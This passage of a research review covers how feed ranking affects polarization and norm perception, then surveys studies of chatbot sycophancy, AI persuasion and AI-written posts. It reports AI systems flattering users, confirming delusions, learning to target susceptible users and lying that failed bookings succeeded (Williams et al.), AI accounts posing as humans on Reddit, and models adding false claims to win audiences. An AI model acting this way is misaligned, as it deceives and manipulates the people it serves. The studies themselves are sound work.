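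The two studies also measured different outcomes. Guess and colleagues looked mainly at polarization, knowledge and voting, which are hard to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Gauthier and colleagues also measured opinions on recent events, which are less settled. A measure of polarization can also miss a shift in one direction, because if both parties' supporters move four points to the right on an issue, the distance between them stays the same.

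The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. Links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, according to Iyer, so even a large change in the order of posts may have changed their political reading very little. On X, about half the posts in participants' feeds were political. The two figures are based on different definitions of politics, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain.

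Feed ranking can change affective polarization under some conditions. In the study by Milli and colleagues, people thought slightly worse of the other side right after reading the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed also changed affective polarization. Seven weeks of X's ordinary ranking may have left polarization unchanged because the ranked and chronological feeds both contained plenty of hostility, or because momentary dislike fades before a survey weeks later.

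So even when a study finds no effect from turning off ranking, the ranking may have influenced users earlier. The finding does suggest that users who turn it off today are unlikely to see their opinions change much.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Critics of engagement-based ranking worry more about how people see one another than about their opinions on Ukraine. William Brady theorizes that users mistake a selection of angry posts for a fair sample of other people, which would lead them to misjudge social norms. He and his colleagues tested this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026). They used Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders write their own ranking software, so they knew exactly how each feed worked.

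The researchers enrolled 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement and another showed them chronologically. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", began with engaging posts but ranked toxic posts and unusually frequent posters lower, and posts that seemed constructive higher. Of the 1,834 people who ever opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and similar shares dropped out of each group.

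The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. The diversified feed reduced people's exposure to toxic and outraged content compared with the engagement feed.

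Much of the toxicity came from accounts that users didn't follow. When toxicity peaked, 15.8% of the posts that the software took from outside users' networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from inside. Ranking software that adds popular posts from the whole platform can therefore make a feed more toxic even if it does little to promote toxic posts from the accounts a user follows.

People with the engagement feed also came to think that their own political side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. This is the best evidence so far that ranking in everyday use can make people see others as more hostile. Their own opinions did not become more extreme. On abortion, immigration, gun control, the environment, taxes and health care, the average difference from the chronological group was less than half a point on a hundred-point scale, and the confidence interval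 excludes a difference of more than two points. They also didn't post, like or share toxic posts more often, and they engaged with them slightly less than the chronological group did.

### Errors in an unexpected direction

The results on norms were more surprising. Brady and colleagues asked users to estimate how much of Bluesky's content was political or toxic, and compared the answers with measurements of the whole platform. They also asked how appropriate other users considered posting toxic political content, on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). The table shows the average errors before the election. Positive numbers mean users guessed too high.

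| What people estimated | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Diversified feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political (pp) | +37 | +33 | +33 |
| Share of posts that are toxic (pp) | +33 | +29 | +31 |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts (points) | +2 | −3 | 0 |

All three groups greatly overestimated how political and toxic Bluesky was. About 6% of posts were toxic by the researchers' measure, but people with a chronological feed put the share at nearly 40%. The software used to measure toxicity may count fewer posts as toxic than people do, which would explain some of the gap. But estimates differed by only a few points between the feeds, so engagement-based ranking didn't cause most of the error.

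The small difference that did appear was the opposite of what Brady's theory predicts. People with the engagement feed saw more political and toxic posts, yet before the election they gave lower, and therefore more accurate, estimates of both. After the election the difference was no longer detectable. The study's supplement describes the combined result as a loss of accuracy, but it scores overestimates as positive, so a lower score for political and toxic posts means a more accurate estimate.

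One possible reason is that the engagement feed drew on posts that were popular across Bluesky, where artists and book lovers were among the most active early users. The most common hashtags in that feed came from these communities, while those in the chronological feed were more often political. People may have formed their impression of the platform from its general character rather than from how many hostile posts they saw.

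The engagement feed also led people to think that others were less tolerant of toxic posts, by about five points. (Brady is quoted as saying the opposite in Northwestern University's press release, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight both support the direction given here.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often attract angry replies, and people who see the fight conclude that the community disapproves. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

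The error was small. Before the election, users of the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about two points, and users of the engagement feed underestimated it by about three. Users of the engagement feed also judged toxic posts about four points more harshly themselves. If seeing fights makes people disapprove of insults, an angry feed could strengthen a useful norm while worsening their impression of their political opponents.

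### Why simulated feeds gave a different answer

Earlier laboratory experiments had given Brady's theory more support. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments by the same research group, in which 7,295 people read feeds on a simulated platform. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favored the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and those who overestimated it were more willing to post it themselves.

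The researchers also tested a "bridging" algorithm, which favors posts that appeal to people on different political sides. It reduced the moral and emotional content, but participants then underestimated how common some of that content was. So a calmer feed is not necessarily more accurate. If a quarter of a community is furious about something, a feed that hides that anger also gives a false picture.

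The two kinds of study probably got different results because of what else people knew. On an invented platform, people can judge what is normal among its users only from the feed. Bluesky users had months of experience and friends on the platform, and had seen a great deal of news about how nasty social media is. This may be why their estimates were so high in every group, and why eight weeks with a different feed changed them so little. The laboratory results may describe newcomers better than established users, but nobody has tested this in the field.

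Bluesky in 2024 was also an unusual place to study distorted views of the other party, because most of its users leaned left. A Democrat there would have seen few Republicans, so the study can't show how much its findings apply to platforms where both sides argue in large numbers.

### Views of society and of one's own life

The evidence on how feeds affect people's impressions of society and of their own lives is much thinner.

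The closest result on perceived danger comes from X, where people who turned on the ranked feed gave higher priority to a group of issues that included crime. They may have come to think crime was common or rising, or they may have kept the same beliefs about crime but become angrier at politicians over it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask people to estimate their local crime rate and compare the answers with police records. None of the feed experiments described here did this.

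The evidence on life satisfaction is better and mostly reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's ranking on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing. Turning it on lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.03 SD, and the margin of error rules out an average fall of much more than 0.1 SD. Milli and colleagues found mixed immediate effects on mood. An average could hide a minority who were badly affected, and the Gauthier study was too small to look for one.

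Studies of people who stop using a platform suggest how large the effect of ranking could be. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks reported slightly better moods than people who left for one week, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If six weeks without the platform improves mood that little, changing the order of posts will probably do less. But leaving also removes pleasant things, such as news from friends, so losing the unpleasant posts may help more than the overall improvement suggests.

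A feed with no hostile or political posts could still make someone less satisfied, by making them envy other people's holidays, new kitchens and engagement rings. This is more likely on Instagram than on X, so the null result from X is weak evidence against it. Guess and colleagues changed the order of posts on Instagram, but they were studying an election and reported political outcomes.

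## Whether chatbots are rewarded for pleasing users instead of informing them

Feeds show more hostility partly because companies rank posts by what users react to. Companies that make chatbots also learn from people's reactions and could make the same mistake. A man who asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding may prefer the reply that takes his side, even if it is bad advice.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

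Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and raters compare two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. Some raters will choose the reply that agrees, because they don't know the claim is false or because agreement sounds kinder. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices learns to score agreement slightly higher, and post-training then makes the chatbot agree more often.

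This last step can magnify a small preference. If raters choose the agreeable reply 59% of the time, the odds in its favor are 0.59 ÷ 0.41 = 1.44. A common form of post-training multiplies the chatbot's own odds of agreeing by 1.44*ᵏ*, where *k* is larger when the developer lets training move the model further from its starting point. With *k* = 5, a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 86% of the time (odds of 1.44⁵ = 6.2). Real training is more complicated because developers also reward accuracy and safety.

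In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human choices to see whether people preferred replies that agreed with them. They used an LLM to rate how far each reply sided with the user.

| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
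| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing chatbots) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless because users are often right, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost, while for such claims in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. How much flattery a company rewards may therefore depend on whom it asks and what it asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy such training would cause.

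Developers also use LLMs in place of human raters, which can introduce the same problem. The Meta team asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model to score well on each quality or on its opposite. Models trained on the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This gap is small, but it nearly doubled in the second half of training and was still growing when training stopped. The team had picked qualities likely to produce a gap, and with 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went both ways.

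### Training on users' own reactions

Users rate chatbot responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for free, whereas companies have to pay professional raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on users' ratings. They used other LLMs to simulate the users, since real users would have been at risk. The chatbot, a small Llama model, behaved well in almost every scenario at first. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged simulated users to take drugs or steal when they wanted to hear that, and told simulated travelers that a failed booking had gone through.

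Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore ran a version of the therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded that kind of encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior with them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

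Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second LLM to remove harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of traveling. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if such people exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

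Five months later, a milder version of the problem reached real users. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that chatbots' memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

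Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. Those reactions were a poor check, because a flattering chatbot does well on any test of whether people like it. By April 27, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the chatbot's instructions. It began restoring the old version the next day.

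*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to hold back a model over its personality even when users liked it. The episode shows that a company can make the mistake Williams and colleagues warned about and fail to notice it before release, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's chatbot had learned to target susceptible people, as the one in the simulation did.

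### How often newer models agree when they shouldn't

Companies' own tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen a good deal since then. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a benchmark website, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering, with lower scores being better. Another Wizwand table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, shows that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early tests of GPT-5. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on a personal research site.

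A company that measures its own product has a reason to choose a flattering test, so comparisons across companies are more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it should object. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. People rarely write such loaded messages, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they do show that making a chatbot pleasant doesn't have to make it sycophantic. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

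The models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who sounded closed to other views, compared with 14% from users who sounded open. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, and real chatbots' memories are often less complete, but testing a chatbot that remembers its users without giving it a profile probably underestimates how often it agrees inappropriately.

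### What flattering advice does to people

A chatbot can correct factual errors and still be sycophantic about personal matters, where users can't look up who is right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, when giving advice, 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Reddit readers aren't an ideal moral standard, though checking against other raters gave similar results.

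Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Afterward, all participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

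| Experiment | Effect on feeling in the right (points) | Effect on willingness to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did, but half a point is still noticeable after one conversation. The researchers also asked some participants to write to the other person in the dispute. After criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsement.

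These numbers measure the gap between endorsement and criticism, with no neutral reply for comparison. Some of the effect may come from critical chatbots making people humbler. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. This is a problem for any chatbot that tries not to take sides, because someone looking for approval may think they have received it.

People rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their chatbot as more objective were more influenced by it.

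### Why agreement makes people overconfident

Someone who reasons correctly can still become overconfident if she mistakes a flattering chatbot for an objective one. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her neighbor's fence crosses the property line, and she thinks a chatbot is right about such questions four times in five. If it agrees with her, she should multiply her odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises them from 1.5 to 6 and makes her 86% sure. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement isn't evidence about the fence, and she should still be 60% sure.

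Steve Rathje, who led the earlier study of posts about political opponents, and other colleagues have tested this with real chatbots. The title of their 2025 preprint, listed in *Pander Score* (2026), gives the main finding: "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also cites the preprint as evidence that chatbots' sycophancy makes people more confident. If sycophancy makes people on both sides of a political question more extreme, they could move further apart while the average opinion stays the same, and an experiment that measured only the average shift would miss the change.

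### Flattery without agreement

A chatbot can also flatter people while arguing against them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the chatbot to hold one of these positions or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to a chatbot.

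A chatbot assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points toward that view on a scale from 0 to 10, while one assigned the view that it had gone too far moved them 0.38 points toward that view. The chatbot with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". A chatbot that only echoed its users would have strengthened each user's existing view, so GPT-4o seems to have favored a position without being assigned one.

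Another LLM judged whether the chatbot was sycophantic in each conversation, for example by praising the user or softening every disagreement until it hardly counted. It found sycophancy in 98% of conversations where the chatbot had no assigned position and 87% of those where it had one. People enjoyed the sycophantic conversations more, felt that the chatbot was closer to their own views and thought it was more persuasive. But their opinions didn't change detectably more or less than other people's.

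That null result is weaker than it sounds. Only about one conversation in eleven was free of sycophancy, so the comparison group was small. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 points, which includes an effect as large as that of the chatbot with no assigned position. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, the researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random.

Still, the two studies are consistent if what matters is whether the chatbot endorses the user's view, not how pleasantly it speaks. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change people's judgment of who was right. In the voice study, the chatbot could praise someone's insight while giving them reasons to change their mind. Removing a chatbot's compliments may therefore leave it just as misleading, even if it becomes less irritating.

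### Repeated advice and personalization

Using a chatbot every evening might affect someone differently from having one conversation in a study. In experiments that ran over time, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. They expected that getting the people closest to them to understand them would take more effort. They also came to see the chatbot as a source of advice comparable to friends and family.

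Personalization alone seems to matter less. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, another group's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third group's knew nothing about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Personalization made no detectable difference to any of this. At first it made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because they found it unsettling that an unfamiliar chatbot knew about them.

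After the five days, people whose chatbot had a memory and people whose chatbot knew nothing about them were less comfortable than before asking friends or experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation. They had no group without a chatbot, so some of the changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

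These results are consistent with the finding that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what chatbots wrote, while Akbulut and colleagues measured how people felt about the chatbots and didn't vary sycophancy. A chatbot could become less reliable as it learns about its user without the user feeling any closer to it.

### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

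Experiments on flattery have to avoid people in crisis, who may be the most easily harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, used other Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

The classifier found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, Claude told people that a conspiracy was stalking them, or that they were prophets, using words like "CONFIRMED". Claude usually did this by sycophantically agreeing with users, and rarely by inventing claims outright. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, got it, and then built increasingly large claims on it. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of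 all conversations. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

These percentages are tiny, but chatbots have many users. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases among them. The count is approximate because the classifier makes mistakes and analyzes only one conversation at a time. It can't be used to determine whether a person already held the belief or later dropped it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, which was higher than for most topics. That figure also includes people handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

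In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users regretted sending a message Claude wrote for them or otherwise acting on its advice. A company can learn from a thumbs-down about harm that a user has noticed, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give one.

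Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get it to take over a user's judgment, then kept the reply the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful replies. The reward model was better than users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

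Falling sycophancy scores don't guarantee that fewer people are being misled. About 60% of the conversations in the December sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that scored much lower. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

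### What companies gain from pleasing users

A company's incentive to flatter users depends partly on how it makes money. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra reply uses computing power and brings in no extra income, so the company has little reason to prolong a conversation, though it needs customers to be satisfied enough to renew. Advertising income grows with the time people spend, so a chatbot company that sells ads has much the same incentive as a company that runs a feed. Usage can also influence decisions directly. Before a release, OpenAI tests how much people use each version as well as how they rate it, so a version that keeps people talking can look like an improvement.

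Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, carry out tasks as well as talking to users. This could make honesty more profitable, since a traveler whose agent books the wrong flight will find out. But users see less of what an agent does than of what a chatbot writes. The simulated booking assistant learned to lie because users rewarded it before they could find out that the booking had failed. Training an agent on ratings given weeks later would reward that lie less.

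Cheng and colleagues think market pressure won't stop chatbots from flattering people, because people prefer the ones that do. But a company that sells subscriptions has a strong reason not to be known for an assistant that agrees with everything, since someone who pays for help with a contract or a computer program needs to hear about mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and later models score better. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, people whose assistant repeatedly slipped in arguments were also slightly less willing to keep using it.

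Customers can only abandon a chatbot for flattering them if they notice the flattery, though. A programmer finds out when the code fails, but a man whose chatbot told him he was right to skip his sister's wedding may never learn that it would have sided with her too. Offering a choice of chatbots doesn't seem to help much either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, letting people choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic chatbots didn't reduce their preference for the sycophantic one.

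It is less clear whether flattery brings in more business. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, but didn't observe whether they did. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed people who used a sycophantic, balanced or challenging chatbot for three weeks, and found no detectable difference between the groups in how their use of it for personal questions changed. In another test, people preferred an ordinary model's replies to those of a specially trained version when asked only which they liked. They chose the trained version more often when asked to consider which would help them discover things about themselves, though not significantly more than half the time. A company that asks only which replies people like may therefore be training its chatbot on choices that the same people would make differently on reflection.

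## How chatbots and feeds could strengthen each other's influence

Few people start political conversations with chatbots, but feeds already have an audience, and the two could combine in three ways. A feed could show AI-written arguments to people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, and researchers have tried this on real users. Competition for attention could make AI-written posts less truthful, though the evidence comes mostly from simulations. A feed could also give people worries that they take to a chatbot, which then confirms or corrects them, but researchers have studied only parts of this process.

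### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their preliminary write-up, describes the method. For each post, LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies and another LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary member's then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply.

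| Who or what wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI that also had the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Using personal information made the replies barely more persuasive, as in the British experiments. Even so, the personalized replies persuaded people more often than 99% of the forum's regular commenters did, and no member said they suspected an AI had written them.

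The comparison with humans is rougher than the table suggests. People choose which posts to answer, and many write only a line or two, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That figure counts every comment, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it suggests that the AI's lead may have been smaller.

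A delta doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. People also come to this forum to have their views challenged. A delta records only the poster's reaction, and nobody measured the reply's effect on other members who could read it.

Some of the AI's success may have come from false claims about who was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. It also cited outside sources more than human members do. The released comments aren't labeled by type of AI reply, so outsiders can't work out how much the invented experiences helped.

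### Why the experiment caused outrage

The AI accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

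Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to follow Reddit's rules and tell participants as much as possible. The university says the lead researcher had left before the study began. The team later apologized and decided not to publish its results.

Critics also worried about the forum itself, because members who suspect that any persuasive stranger may be a machine have less reason to listen to human ones. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on members. That method is much less intrusive, but it can't show how an unsuspecting person would reply.

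### AI-written posts in today's feeds

AI-written posts are now common on some platforms. According to 404 Media, Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that AI had written one in four posts of more than 250 words, and 41% of such posts on LinkedIn. But humans had written 98% of the replies on Reddit, so AI comments like those the Zurich team tested still seem to be rare there. These figures may not apply to other users, because people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts.

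Engagement gives people a reason to use AI to write their posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing or editing. Among posts by the same person, each increase of 0.1 in the score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because AI-assisted posts were longer. People whose scores rose over time also gained engagement and posted 10.7% more often. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so some people may have become more ambitious and changed several habits at once.

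Little of this text is political. About 1.6% of posts by the heaviest AI users were about politics, compared with 5.9% of posts by the lightest users, whose writing is presumably closer to how people wrote before AI.

Organized campaigns are harder to count. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026), but that figure leaves out the attempts that succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. They also note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. For example, a post that moved two million readers by 0.1 points each would change average opinion as much as 15,500 conversations that each moved someone 12.9 points. Nobody has shown that AI-written posts have such an effect,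 but most experiments couldn't detect one that small.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition for attention could make AI-written posts less truthful even if no author intends to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people, each with a different persona, who compared two versions of each text and chose the one they preferred.

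El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the simulated people preferred. The table shows a variant in which the model also learned to predict those people's comments. A model that training did not improve would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
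| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one social media post, Qwen or Llama raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more often, so popularity and truth don't always conflict. In the abstract, a 6.3% gain in sales appears beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods.

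Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with training but won hardly any more often. This suggests that some of the errors came from the training itself, regardless of what the audience liked. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen versions of the pitches would help separate the effect of training from the effect of audience preferences.

Simulated people also can't show what would happen in a real feed. They read both messages and always choose one, whereas real users scroll past most posts, see other people's objections and may remember who misled them last time. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That is close to the simulated result, but it doesn't show that people preferred those pitches because of the false claims, or that they believed them. El and Zou didn't test the campaign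 statements or social media posts on real people.

In their LinkedIn study, Wu and colleagues didn't check whether posts were true, but they found that posts with links drew 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts. AI-assisted posts also had fewer links. This suggests that an author who wants attention has some reason to leave out the sources that would let readers check a claim.

### Taking a worry from the feed to a chatbot

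Suppose a man sees several posts about burglaries in his feed and asks a chatbot whether his town is becoming dangerous. The chatbot may look up the police figures or sycophantically agree that he is right to worry, but either way the feed led him to raise the subject. Feeds could therefore give chatbots a natural opening for their arguments, which the assistant in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion rarely had.

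Researchers can observe part of this on X, where users can publicly ask Grok whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests to check posts, sent to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both chatbots rated the same post, they gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time, so the two parties' supporters may sometimes get different answers.

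These requests often concern posts that are true. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Excluding sarcastic requests barely changed the result. A chatbot can therefore correct unnecessary doubt as well as false belief, if its verdicts are right.

Chatbots' accuracy at fact-checking is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers disagree too. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a larger comparison by the same team, covering 188 posts, where the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%.

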